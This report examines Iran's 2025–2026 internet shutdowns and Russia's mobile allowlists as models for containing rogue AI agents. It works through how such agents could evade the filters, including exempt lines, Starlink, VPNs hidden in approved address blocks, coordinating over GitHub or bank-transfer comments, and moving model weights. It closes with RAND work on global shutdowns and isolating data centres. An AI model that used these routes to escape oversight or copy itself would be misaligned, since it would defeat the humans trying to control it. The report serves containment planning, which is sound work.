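Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Connections got worse over the next five days, and on 18 June international traffic almost stopped. The government said it was restricting traffic to deter Israeli cyberattacks. Aceto and colleagues describe a filter at the national gateway that falsified answers from the domain name system, inspected packets and let through only some protocols. They report that international traffic fell by about 90%. Filterwatch reports a fall of as much as 97%, which may describe the worst hours rather than the whole period.

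The best measurements from inside the country come from *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, by Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, who happened to be testing Iran's ordinary censorship from a rented Iranian server when the war began. They sent requests to their own server in Germany, labelling each with one of 9,000 popular domain names, and counted a name as censored if more than half of its requests failed. The table gives the share of names censored by this measure.

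| Type of request | Before 13 June | Between 13 and 18 June | After 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name lookup over UDP | 15% | 17% | 89% |
| Domain name lookup over TCP | 15% | 97% | 15% |
| Unencrypted web request | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Encrypted web request over TCP | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Web request over QUIC | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary web requests were barely affected. On this server, an agent could have called a model abroad or used a web-based message board almost as easily on 17 June as a week earlier, as long as the service's name was not already on Iran's blocklist. Losing QUIC would have hindered it little. The researchers attribute the failed lookups after 25 June to general trouble with UDP, because the failures did not depend on which name was looked up.

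They could not measure anything during the cutoff itself because their server became unreachable sometime between 13:10 and 14:00 UTC on 18 June. They did not regain access until 25 June, although Cloudflare had seen some Iranian traffic return from 21 June. Iran's networks recovered at different times, so one server cannot represent the whole country.

*Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour 2025), a single-author preprint, reports tests on fixed and mobile lines in which only domain name lookups and web requests got through. In these tests, all other traffic, including SSH, disappeared at one point near the border.

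The Paderborn results partly support this, since web requests over TCP kept working while QUIC failed completely. Other results fit Aryapour's account poorly. The Paderborn group's SSH connections to its server were unstable but still worked after 13 June, until the cutoff on 18 June, and nearly all its lookups over TCP failed during the same period. The group also found signs of two separate devices injecting false replies, one of which seemed inactive on 11 June, so the filtering may have been less uniform than Aryapour suggests.

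Aryapour gives no test dates, sample sizes or data, so his tests may describe other days or other networks. The Paderborn group can't rule out his account for the cutoff itself, because it checked its server with SSH and ping. A filter that passes only web traffic would block both, so the server would have seemed unreachable even if web traffic was getting through. Cloudflare's count of web requests from Iran is better evidence. It was near zero by the evening of 18 June, so most people could not use the web abroad on the worst days, whatever the protocol rules were.

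The sources also disagree about how long the shutdown lasted. Anonymous and colleagues conclude that the complete cutoff lasted about two days, with several days of disruption on either side. Filterwatch gives 60.5 hours in one passage and four days in another, while Aceto and colleagues put the whole disturbance at about two weeks.

A protocol filter by itself would do little against agents, because nearly everything they need can travel as ordinary web traffic. It would stop a Bitcoin full node, which connects to other nodes using its own protocol, and it would make remote servers harder to manage.

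GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, stayed reachable during the June cutoff through an allowlisted address, and Iranians used it to exchange reports about the shutdown. Any allowed site where users can write to each other can serve as a message board like the one the July 2026 agents shared.

### The evening of 8 January 2026

Iran's next nationwide shutdown followed ten days of growing protests and local slowdowns. It unfolded in stages over about seven hours.

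| UTC | Iranian time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:42 | 15:12 | The main gateway's operator begins withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer address system |
| 11:50 | 15:20 | 98.5% of Iran's IPv6 address space has lost its routes |
| 16:30 | 20:00 | IPv4 traffic begins to collapse |
| 18:45 | 22:15 | Almost no traffic enters or leaves |
| 19:00 | 22:30 | The operator disconnects from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom |

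Some published accounts give local times that are an hour too early. The Internet Society (2026) also reports that traffic was near zero by about 16:45 UTC, two hours earlier than Madory reports. The Internet Society used Cloudflare's data and Madory used Kentik's, and the two companies measure different parts of Iran's traffic.

The loss of IPv6 routes affected few people directly. IPv6 carried less than 1% of the data entering Iran, although it accounted for about 12% of the human requests that Cloudflare saw. Filterwatch believes the authorities wanted to push traffic onto IPv4, where their inspection equipment works better. That is plausible, but they may also have cut IPv6 first because the fewest people would miss it.

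More than 98% of IPv4 routes stayed up, so the routing tables abroad looked almost normal. But in reachability tests by IODA, an outage monitor at Georgia Tech, the share of addresses that responded fell to about 3%. Aceto and colleagues suggest that the remaining responses were either measurement error or came from exempt users.

Unlike the shutdowns of 2019 and June 2025, this one also took down much of the country's internal communication. Filterwatch says the outage included the domestic network, text messages, mobile phones, landlines and even the SIM cards that normally give privileged users unrestricted access. For AI agents, losing internal communication would be far more serious than losing foreign links, because it could separate copies inside the country from each other.

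It is unclear how complete the domestic shutdown was. Elsewhere in the same report, Filterwatch says that the domestic infrastructure stayed operational and that a messaging app running on it served at least hundreds of thousands of people. Some parts probably failed for longer than others. Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, and domestic platforms by the 17th. Nobody measured whether machines inside a single data centre could still reach each other, but shutting down the networks between providers would not have cut those connections.

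By the middle of the month the authorities were restoring some phone lines and allowing selected services. According to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026), these services included government websites, approved news outlets, banks, shops, and some health and education platforms.

A few users never lost access to the global internet for long. Universities regained access for several hours on 9 January through a separate academic gateway. From 13 January, traffic to the main gateway operator's own network rose and fell with the time of day, which Madory takes as a sign that some users were exempt from the cutoff. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) tracked 97 verified accounts on X that listed Iran as their location and found that 64 kept posting during the ten days from 8 January.

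ASL19 drew its sample from a website that lists accounts with suspected privileges, so the 64 accounts are evidence that exemptions existed but can't be used to estimate how common they were. Some of the account holders may also have used satellite links or had helpers abroad. A government spokeswoman has since confirmed the exemptions, saying in March that access was going to people "who can better deliver the message".

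One government adviser gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters at the height of the shutdown, according to Filterwatch. Such a call needs perhaps 3 Mbit/s. At that rate, an agent using the same connection could have transferred a 16 GB model in 12 hours.

Published figures for the length of this shutdown range from about seven days, in New Lines Magazine, to more than three weeks. Aceto and colleagues count ten days, ending with the first signs of recovery on 18 January. IODA reports nearly 20 days, and Anonymous and colleagues date the end to 1 February. The longer counts include at least part of a period when Iran was back online under much tighter rules.

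### An allowlist with leaks

Google's search page became reachable again around 18 January, while almost everything else abroad stayed blocked. The authorities apparently kept adjusting the rules. On 25 and 26 January, Cloudflare saw traffic return and disappear several times within a day. Access reopened more broadly on the night of 26 January.

Aceto and colleagues report traffic at only 25% of its earlier level in the first days after this reopening. By 12 February, it had reached 58.9%, according to Filterwatch. Cloudflare recorded a sudden drop of about half around 11 February, which does not appear in IODA's data. The monitors evidently did not measure the same network, and no single percentage fits the whole month.

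NetBlocks called the new arrangement an allowlist but published no supporting data. Aceto and colleagues found support for that description in tests by OONI volunteers, where WhatsApp went from generally accessible to completely blocked and many more websites failed than before. However, a much longer blocklist would produce the same results. To tell the two apart, someone would have to test sites too obscure to be on any blocklist.

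There is also evidence that unlisted traffic got through. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, reports that Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, reached more than four million daily users while traffic was coming back in stages between 18 and 27 January. OONI's tests after the shutdown still found Psiphon blocked, so it probably worked only on some networks or by some routes. On 27 January, users also told Filterwatch that more VPNs had started working. A strict allowlist would have blocked Psiphon and these VPNs, so Iran in late January probably had a mixture of allowed services, blocked services and a good deal of other traffic that got through the filter, either by mistake or because officials allowed it.

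The allowed foreign services reportedly included Google, Bing, Gmail, Outlook, Google Meet, the Apple and Google app stores, ChatGPT and GitHub. An operator trying to contain AI agents would have to consider carefully whether to allow ChatGPT and GitHub.

The list's entry for ChatGPT gives only the product's name, so it's unclear which addresses the gateway allowed. If they included OpenAI's API as well as the website, agents in Iran could have run on a strong model abroad without its weights ever entering the country. OpenAI could still refuse to serve such agents, and it can see far more of what they are doing than a filter can detect.

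GitHub is harder to police. While it is on the allowlist, agents can use it to exchange messages, share programs and perhaps store a small model in pieces. Because its pages are encrypted, only GitHub itself can block these uses while allowing harmless ones. Removing it from the list would cut off the agents but also Iran's programmers, who need it for ordinary work. Gmail and Outlook pose the same problem, since agents can coordinate by email.

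Iran also used an allowlist to decide which people got access. At Tehran's chamber of commerce, a trial scheme required traders to prove their identity in person, register fixed addresses and sign a promise not to misuse their access. An AI agent would need a human accomplice to meet these requirements, but it could instead break into the computer of a trader who had already met them.

### From 28 February to 26 May

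On 28 February, soon after the first American and Israeli strikes, most foreign traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC and much of the rest at 11:47. This time the domestic network kept running from the start. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) describes a much smoother changeover than in January. News agencies soon published lists of domestic sites for maps, translation, video and messaging. People could still call abroad, but the authorities blocked incoming international calls.

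The second shutdown would have disrupted AI agents inside Iran less than the first, because the domestic network could still carry their messages, payments and model files.

The monitors again disagree about how much foreign traffic was left. Madory puts it below 1% of normal in mid-March. Filterwatch reported that Cloudflare's data showed a fall of more than 98% from the week before, while Aceto and colleagues read Cloudflare's figures as less than 0.1% of the earlier maximum. About 3% of addresses still responded to IODA in late April.

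The remaining traffic grew as Iran let more people through. By the 48th day, it was orders of magnitude above the level of the January shutdown, according to Madory (2026) in *Iran's Internet Blackout*. ASL19 counted nearly 40,000 posts from its sample of accounts between 28 February and 23 April. The posts came from a wider group than in January, including journalists, academics, members of parliament and military channels.

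Under the Internet Pro plan, mobile operators sold some of the new access to approved businesses through special SIM cards. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* (2026) dates the first reports to 25 February, when one operator offered the service to its first 500 customers. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) says the government officially unveiled the plan on 14 April. Buyers needed a business licence and an identity check, but Filterwatch saw little effort to ensure they used the line only for business.

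The card cost 2,178,000 tomans. Data cost 8,000 tomans per gigabyte, or 40,000 for sites that Iran normally blocks, which Filterwatch converts to about $0.05 and $0.25. At those prices, a 16 GB model would cost between $0.80 and $4 to download, and a 1 TB model between $50 and $250. An agent that could rent a server could afford that. The identity check and the licence would be the main obstacles, unless a licensed company ran the agent itself or failed to notice that someone had taken over one of its machines.

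People without a licence turned to informal sellers. Payande (2026), in *The price of access*, interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran and found that from the second week of the war sellers offered access to the foreign internet for 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte (400,000 to 700,000 tomans, or about $2.50 to $4.40 at Filterwatch's exchange rate). Transferring the 16 GB model would cost $40 to $70, and the 1 TB model $2,500 to $4,400, if the connection lasted long enough, but Filterwatch describes such connections as sporadic, unstable and short-lived.

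Ten interviews are too few to establish a market price. Payande's interviewees said that Internet Pro gave access to only a narrow set of services, whereas Filterwatch reports advertisements for unfiltered access. Different operators may have sold different products under the same name.

Iran began to lift the cutoff on 26 May, though Anonymous and colleagues give 25 May as the end. Zaikova's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout* reports that NetBlocks measured the cutoff at 2,093 hours. This is 87 days and 5 hours, which matches the period from the morning of 28 February to the afternoon of 26 May. The usual figure of 88 days includes both the first and last dates.

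### How the remaining traffic got out

Aceto and colleagues conclude that a strict allowlist defeats almost every circumvention tool that relies on the country's own internet connections. These tools usually need a server that the censor has not yet found, and an allowlist blocks such servers by default.

This conclusion is based more on reasoning than on tests. Aceto and colleagues note that nobody could test for censorship from inside during the January shutdown. Filterwatch received reports that most VPNs failed then, but that a few connections had minor success. Traffic was very low in January, so no tool restored access for many people.

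The sales of foreign access after 28 February probably don't contradict this finding. Payande suspects that the sellers used a limited number of controlled gateways. Madory reports that exempt users were sharing their access, and that the remaining traffic fell on 15 March, when the authorities reportedly cracked down on exempt users and organisations. If most of the leaked traffic came through exempt users, the filter was working as designed and the weakness was in the exemptions.

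That would also explain the difference between the two shutdowns. In January Iran allowed few exceptions, and almost no traffic crossed the border. By April it allowed many more exceptions, and traffic had grown accordingly.

Equipment failures played a smaller part. On 12 March, foreign access came back for 40 minutes on one large fixed-line network, apparently because a routing fault had disabled the block there. A program that checked the connection every minute would have noticed, even if a person might not have. At 100 Mbit/s, 40 minutes is long enough to download 30 GB, which is more than the size of a small AI model.

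An operator using a strict allowlist against agents would have to guard every exempt machine against break-ins. Exempt newsrooms, traders and government offices would be attractive targets, since one of their computers could relay traffic for every agent that can reach it over the domestic network.

### From percentages to data rates

None of the monitors publishes Iran's traffic in bits per second, but the country's reported capacity gives a rough upper limit. Iran Daily's *Iran's Internet bandwidth doubled in three years* quotes the communications minister as saying that capacity had risen from 5.4 to 10.7 "terabytes" per second since August 2021. He must have meant terabits, because 10.7 terabytes per second would be about 86 Tbit/s. In 2014, TIC, the state company that runs the main gateway, planned only 14.6 Tbit/s for all of Iran's border crossings within five years.

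The minister did not say whether all of the 10.7 Tbit/s was international. Operators also don't run their links full, so traffic is lower than capacity. The rates in the table are therefore upper limits, and the true rates were probably several times lower. The last column divides each rate equally among 90 million people.

| Period | Traffic left | At most | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 10% | 1.07 Tbit/s | 12 kbit/s |
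| June 2025, worst hours | About 3% | 320 Gbit/s | 3.6 kbit/s |
| Late January 2026 | About 25% | 2.7 Tbit/s | 30 kbit/s |
| 12 February 2026 | 58.9% | 6.3 Tbit/s | 70 kbit/s |
| March 2026, Kentik | Under 1% | 107 Gbit/s | 1.2 kbit/s |
| Early March 2026, Cloudflare | Under 0.1% | 10.7 Gbit/s | 0.1 kbit/s |

Most people got no bandwidth and a few had fast lines. If normal traffic was only a tenth of capacity, one per cent of normal traffic would still be 10.7 Gbit/s. A single user with all of that could transfer a 1 TB model in about 12 minutes.

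The January shutdown was tighter. If the traffic Madory saw in April was about 1% of normal, and January's was at least a hundred times lower, then January's was at most 0.01% of normal, or about 1 Gbit/s. That is still enough to carry 1 TB in roughly two hours. A cutoff that looks total on a national graph can therefore leave agents on an exempt line with plenty of bandwidth while disconnecting all others.

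These figures count only the traffic people used, so exempt users' lines could probably have carried more. But a large transfer might have stood out more than usual. When a whole country is exchanging 1 Gbit/s with the outside world, a single 500 Mbit/s download increases that traffic by half.

### Satellite links

Satellite internet bypasses the gateway. Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, has worked in Iran since 2022 without a licence from the Iranian government. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50,000 smuggled terminals. In January 2026, Starlink dropped its subscription fee for users in Iran.

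Iran responded with jamming, which observers reported from 11 January. Connections in some areas lost up to 80% of packets at times, while those elsewhere were affected little or not at all. In early March, Filterwatch had seen no direct jamming of Starlink in Iran for two days, only interference with satellite navigation, which hardly affected users.

At 80% packet loss, a message that fits in one packet needs five attempts on average, which an agent could tolerate. A 100 Mbit/s link could deliver at most 20 Mbit/s, enough in principle to move a 16 GB model in under two hours, but an ordinary download would probably run far below that limit. Jamming at this level would be a real obstacle to moving weights but only a minor one to coordination. To be effective, it would also have to cover the right places all the time, which Iran did not manage.

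The number of Starlink terminals was a tighter limit. Payande reports that equipment costing about $550 in neighbouring countries resold for up to $2,000, and Filterwatch heard of a price of $4,000 in early March. Possessing a terminal is illegal, and Madory mentions a recent law that treats using Starlink as espionage, punishable by death. An AI agent would need a person willing to risk punishment to install a dish.

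Terminal owners also shared their links with friends and family over the domestic network. Filterwatch estimates that sharing could multiply the reach of each terminal by up to 20. An agent in a data centre could then connect through somebody else's dish. The January shutdown would have interrupted this because it took down the domestic network, but the March shutdown left that network up and would have allowed it.

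Iran has also tried to stop Starlink by legal means. In November 2025 a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body that oversees radio frequencies, urged Norway to have the operator disable its terminals in Iran. Norway and the United States share responsibility for Starlink's registration. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued.

### The cost to Iran

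IODA reports that the fact-checking group FactNameh put the cost of the second shutdown at about $40 million a day, but does not explain how FactNameh got this figure. Over 88 days, that would be about $3.5 billion. For the January shutdown, Filterwatch reports losses of 5 trillion tomans a day, or roughly $31 million at its March exchange rate. Payande suggests "hundreds of trillions" of rials a month, which is at most about $21 million a day.

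The estimates agree on the order of magnitude, but it is hard to separate the cost of the shutdown from the cost of the war. Bombing, strikes and closed shops would have reduced online sales anyway. Iran's communications minister says around 10 million people depend on the digital economy, so a loss of $40 million a day would be about $4 a day for each of them.

Iran has looked for less damaging alternatives to a full cutoff since at least 2022, when it shut down mobile networks at night during protests but left fixed lines on. The shutdowns totalled about 100 hours over two weeks, and traffic on the fixed lines rose. They suited a government that wanted people off the streets in the evening, but would barely have affected an agent in a data centre.

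The exceptions of 2026 served a similar purpose. Domestic services kept banks and shops running, and Internet Pro let some companies trade abroad, but these exceptions did not prevent serious damage. IODA reports that online retail collapsed even though Internet Pro was on sale, and Payande describes layoffs in software, marketing and finance. None of the estimates separates the weeks of the allowlist from the weeks of full cutoff, so they cannot show how much money an allowlist saves.

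## Russia's allowlists for mobile internet

Russia uses its allowlist mainly for mobile data. Iran applied its own at the national gateway, so it covered almost every connection in the country. While Russia's allowlist is in force, a phone using mobile data can open only services that the Ministry of Digital Development has approved. A computer on a fixed line can usually still reach anything that Russia doesn't otherwise block.

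### From blackouts to approved services

Russia began mass shutdowns of mobile internet in May 2025, according to Mediazona's *Running from Wi‑Fi to Wi‑Fi* (2026). The authorities say they are defending against Ukrainian drones, and the claim has a technical basis. The technology news site CNews reports that Russian SIM cards have turned up increasingly often in downed drones since 2024. A drone with an ordinary 4G modem can send its position and even live video over the phone network. Operators can hardly identify these cards in real time, so they cut off everyone in the area.

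Officially, the measure thus targets machines that use an ordinary connection, as an AI agent would. Its effectiveness even against drones is unclear. Mediazona reports that strikes continue in southern Russia, but nobody knows how many would have succeeded with the network on. Shutdowns have also reached cities far from the front, such as Omsk. In *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns*, the research centre OSW regards the security argument as largely a pretext for isolating Russians from independent information.

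Blackouts also stopped taxis, card payments and bus apps. In August 2025 the Kremlin announced that approved services would stay available, and the ministry published a first list of 57 sites in September. That autumn, mobile internet began returning to the regions with only approved services available, according to Meduza's *The whole country will feel it soon* (2025). Fenbert reports 37,166 hours of outages for the year in *Russia's internet blackouts spread to St. Petersburg, residents say*. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the total must combine outages in different places.

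In February 2026 the lower house of parliament passed a bill letting the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, demand that operators shut down mobile service. An amendment removed the requirement for a security threat. In March the restrictions reached central Moscow. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) found complaints of full or partial outages from at least 23 Moscow districts between 6 and 10 March, and Fenbert dates widespread restrictions there to 13 March. According to the news outlet The Bell, cited by Mediazona, the FSB gave operators lists of base stations to disable.

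The Insider's *Internet in central Moscow restored after weeks of shutdowns* reports that only approved sites were available in some parts of Moscow. An allowlist needs a working base station, so approved services also failed where operators switched off mobile data altogether. The restrictions in central Moscow lasted more than two weeks according to The Insider, and nearly three according to Mediazona. On 22 March outages surged in St Petersburg, where residents of several central districts could open only approved sites and reported no drone alerts.

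Allowlist mode has since become routine. Officials announced limits on mobile internet in central Moscow for 27 to 29 October, during two international meetings, according to UA.News' *W Rosji przygotowuje się ograniczenia dotyczące zagranicznego ruchu internetowego dla obywateli*. The same outlet reported in a headline that Buryatia, in eastern Siberia, would have its mobile internet blocked until the war ends.

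### What a session count measures

The best figures on how often phones are in allowlist mode come from Vigo, a Russian company that makes network monitoring tools. The business daily Kommersant published Vigo's analysis of about a billion mobile sessions.

| Area | Sessions without restrictions, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Central Federal District | 30.5% |
| Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions, on the Ukrainian border | 12% |
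| Moscow and the surrounding region | About 49% |
| St Petersburg | 43.9% |
| Leningrad region, around St Petersburg | 58.9% |

In the remaining sessions, users could reach only approved services. These restricted sessions made up nearly nine in ten in the border regions and about a quarter in the Jewish Autonomous Region in the far east, which had the least restricted service in the country in June.

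The share of unrestricted sessions fell within six months by 70.6 percentage points in Bryansk, 69.8 in Kursk and 65.8 in Belgorod, according to Vigo figures cited in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026). The three regions must therefore have started at about 81% on average.

Kommersant also reports that allowlist connections in central Russia rose by 31% from January to July. This probably means 31 percentage points, which would put unrestricted sessions at about 61% in January. Vigo's product director told the business magazine Inc. Russia that the unrestricted share had roughly halved by August, which fits that reading.

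These figures do not show how much data people lost. Meduza's headline for its summary gave a share of "traffic", but the figures count sessions, so checking a bus time counts as much as watching a film. If 30 of every 100 sessions were unrestricted and averaged 50 MB, while the other 70 averaged 5 MB, the unrestricted sessions would carry 81% of the data. The figures also do not measure the share of hours or people, since reopening an app adds a session each time.

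Data volumes fell less sharply. Aris cites figures from SberMobile, a mobile operator, showing that data use fell by 22% nationally, about 30% in Moscow and 40% in Kursk in the first half of 2026. One operator's customers may not be typical, and some of the lost traffic probably moved to Wi-Fi. Still, mobile data use fell by well under half over those months in a region where nearly nine in ten sessions were restricted by July, so approved services can evidently carry a lot of traffic.

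Vigo has a commercial interest in the subject. Its product director says the company has spent almost four months trying to get on the list, and he has called for simpler rules. That is no reason to think Vigo invented the trend, but outsiders can't easily check its figures.

### How a service gets on the list

The list grew from 57 sites in September 2025 to more than 500 services by April 2026 and over 900 by November. It includes the state services portal Gosuslugi, the social network VK, the messenger Max, Yandex's services, online marketplaces, taxi firms and some news sites. The ministry publishes additions but not the full list.

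To get on the allowlist, a company needs a proposal from the federal body responsible for its field and approval from the security agencies, and all of its computing equipment must be in Russia, according to CNews. Kommersant adds that a service must prevent users from hiding their address or setting up a proxy, a relay that passes their traffic elsewhere. No law sets out the procedure or a deadline. In October the ministry was drafting common rules, partly because operators had been adding their own business partners, so the approved sites differed between networks.

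The minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in November that the list was close to its technical limit. Alexei Smirnov, chairman of the software company Basalt SPO, told Kommersant that every operator has to check every request from every subscriber in the affected area, which takes processing capacity. Another expert told the paper that the ministry had not explained the limit. Each service may use many addresses, so the set of rules could be much longer than the nine hundred names, which are not many for a computer to search.

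According to the magazine Expert, Shadaev said the main criterion for filling the list's few places is a service's daily audience. This is a sensible way to keep as many residents as possible connected, but it favours social networks and marketplaces, where millions of people can write to each other. Shadaev now wants to add less popular but vital services, such as medical apps and apps for charging electric cars. These would probably give agents fewer ways to communicate than social networks and marketplaces do.

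### Banks and payments

Banks face additional conditions. The newspaper Izvestia reports that the FSB requires them to install SORM, equipment that gives the security services access to stored communications. Bank customers can attach comments to transfers, and a security analyst told Kommersant that these could in theory count as correspondence. Banks must keep such messages for three years.

Many banks have been slow to comply because the equipment is expensive and has little business use. In June the head of Russia's banking association told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that officials had agreed to include ten of about 300 banks. Expert named only six in November: VTB, Alfa-Bank, PSB, MTS Bank, Gazprombank and OTP Bank. The other four may have been waiting to join.

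Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was not among the six. In July it failed to load on any of the four main mobile networks. Aris describes this as a fault in the allowlist, but Sberbank was probably not listed. In November a member of parliament told the radio station Govorit Moskva that he could open the bank's app without trouble during shutdowns. His operator may have had its own list that included Sberbank, or he may have been using Wi-Fi.

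A presidential order of 30 May 2026 requires payment systems, Gosuslugi and medical systems to keep working without interruption during mobile restrictions. The allowlist also includes Mir, the national card system, and SBP, which moves money between accounts at different banks.

An agent that controlled an account at one of the listed banks could therefore pay a Russian hosting company from a phone in allowlist mode. It could not use the phone to reach an exchange abroad directly, because all the approved services run in Russia. Its purchases would depend on which accounts it could open or take over, and on whether the bank noticed. Filtering the network does not help with either problem, but a bank may be able to help by checking identities and freezing accounts.

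### Restricting phones and restricting servers

Phones are a small part of the problem with AI agents. Mobile operators apply the allowlist in their own networks, which a phone's data reaches by radio through a base station. An agent on a rented server in a Moscow data centre sends its data through the hosting company's fixed line instead, so the mobile allowlist has no effect on it.

During a mobile shutdown, that agent could still call a model abroad, download weights and exchange messages with other agents. Its connection would be subject to the limits on fixed lines, including blocked sites and any inspection boxes along the route. A person supervising the agent by phone might lose contact with it, leaving it running with less human oversight.

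The allowlists would also leave most agents on home devices unaffected, because televisions and ovens usually connect through Wi-Fi and a fixed line. They would affect an agent on a phone, or on a computer that relies on a mobile modem, until the device connected to Wi-Fi. Residents also switch to Wi-Fi, and Aris reports that operators are steering customers towards wired internet.

OSW says the government has also throttled fibre broadband in cities such as St Petersburg, but gives no speeds. UA.News, citing the magazine *Forbes*, reports that the ministry may route all foreign traffic through inspection boxes and cap its volume. Such a cap could slow the transfer of model weights if it covered data centres, but the report describes it as a limit for users. One telecoms expert warned that separating foreign from domestic traffic is very difficult, partly because data often passes through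 other countries on its way.

Russia also plans to cut off phones and tablets missing from a state register from mobile networks starting in April 2027, according to UA.News' *W Rosji zaczną odłączać niezarejestrowane smartfony od sieci komórkowej*. Until its owner registers it, a device can reach only emergency numbers and Gosuslugi. This is in effect an allowlist for devices. It could hinder someone who buys a batch of modems for agents, but a server in a data centre doesn't need to be registered.

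Russia would find it hard to extend the mobile allowlist to data centres without changing how the list works. All the approved services run on servers inside the country, and many of those servers need software updates and connections to other companies. In November President Putin signed a decree that lets the authorities require data centres to reserve 10% of their space and computing capacity. The St Petersburg magazine Sobaka.ru relays a report that this reserve is for systems on the allowlist. An operator trying to contain agents would have to keep the approved servers running while restricting the other customers in the same buildings.

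### Approved services as channels

Hosting companies often hold addresses in blocks. The head of the hosting company RUVDS says in CNews' *Власти начали зачистку «белых списков», чтобы найти в них спрятанные VPN* (2026) that when one customer gets a site approved, the whole block goes on the allowlist. VPN operators in Russia have already used this. A phone in allowlist mode can connect to a VPN server at an approved address, and the server passes the traffic on through its fixed line.

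An agent could do the same by renting a server in the right block. In August 2026 the ministry, with the FSB's support, asked hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks, which should close this route where they comply. An approved customer could still change what its server does. A source quoted in Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes people who register as an online shop and later offer a VPN. Services therefore need to be checked after approval as well as before.

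False labels can also get traffic past an allowlist. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* describes VPN methods that put the name of an approved site, such as one run by VK or Yandex, in the unencrypted label of a connection to a different server. A filter that checked the destination address as well as the name would stop this, unless the server also had an approved address.

Agents may not need these tricks, because they can use approved services as ordinary customers do. Two agents with VK accounts could coordinate in private messages. The allowlist also does not slow approved services. If an approved service let users store large files, a phone could upload a 16 GB model to it in about 43 minutes at 50 Mbit/s.

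Services differ in how much they let users send each other. A bus timetable carries almost nothing from one user to another. Comments on bank transfers could carry short instructions, but at 200 bytes each, sending a 16 GB model would take 80 million transfers. Email and file storage could carry both instructions and model weights. An operator could approve timetables and payments with little risk that they would be used to move weights, and either leave out file storage or limit how much each account may upload.

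The more services the allowlist leaves out, the harder life is for residents. OSW cites preliminary estimates that the March disruption cost Moscow businesses about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day. Smirnov says that firms providing electronic paperwork for road freight are helpless in a shutdown, and that many don't know how to get on the list. Adding each such firm makes life easier for residents but gives the authorities one more service to watch.

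The companies do much of that monitoring. Mediazona reports that in March the ministry told more than twenty large internet companies to block customers who use VPNs or risk losing their place on the list. An operator worried about AI agents could make similar demands, such as requiring companies to close accounts that behave like automated ones. The checks would then be done by companies that can read the messages. But agents can encrypt a message before they post it, and a company that earns money from busy accounts may not check carefully.

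Another proposal would approve users instead of services. In spring 2026, the head of the mobile operator VimpelCom suggested giving full access to subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as human rather than as drone-piloting software. Aris reads this as an admission that the allowlist was only a quick fix. The proposal could keep many more services open to residents, but an agent that had taken over a person's phone would also get full access.

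## Imposing partial restrictions from outside the country

Iran and Russia restricted traffic by giving orders to their own networks, an option that outsiders trying to contain AI agents in another country would not have. No published plan seems to exist for partially restricting a single country's internet from outside. The closest work is about shutting down the internet everywhere.

### RAND's analysis of a global shutdown

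Vermeer, who works at the research organisation RAND, asks in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He considers shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and using AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

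One way to shut down the internet is to make the largest carriers withdraw their route announcements. These carriers, called Tier 1 networks, reach the whole internet without paying anyone else, and almost everything would become unreachable if they all did this at once. But the United States would need control of nearly all of them, and most of them are probably headquartered abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

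Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be an easier target. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the 13 root servers at the top of it. However, other servers keep copies of the records, so most names would keep working for about a day. Even an AI that wasn't very clever could also avoid using names by working from a saved list of numerical addresses.

The physical option is to disconnect undersea cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to swap traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, so Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take slower routes. This would in effect be a crude global throttle, mainly delaying the copying of large weights files.

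Vermeer concludes that a shutdown might contain a rogue AI but would not remove it, and that people would have to organise the removal without the internet. He deliberately leaves out more local options, such as splitting networks or cutting power to data centres, but says they are probably critical to an overall strategy.

His conclusion therefore may not hold for a single country. Some of his objections are weaker in that case, because the outsiders would keep their own internet and have fewer links to deal with. But removing the agents would be harder in one respect, because the computers would be in a state that refuses to act. He does not consider a refuge state, so these points are inferences from his argument.

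### Tracing agents and isolating data centres

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes a short list of emergency measures. One is to find the hardware that a rogue AI runs on, for example through its IP address, and switch it off. This would be fairly simple if the AI were in a few known data centres, but might be impossible if it had spread across many home computers. To slow its spread, the paper proposes strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance job websites. Its last resorts include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

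The paper doesn't discuss limiting a country's internet traffic. Its list is a starting point for research and includes no test results, but the identity checks are relevant here because foreign companies could introduce them without the refuge state's help.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US government officials, took the roles of senior national security officials. They first had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

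Players wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading if a rogue AI was responsible, but to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China was. They thought doing both would be very difficult. They considered it worthwhile to isolate possibly compromised data centres whoever was responsible. They also wanted to shut down particular systems and unplug vulnerable infrastructure, but doubted that the government had the means or knew what to unplug first.

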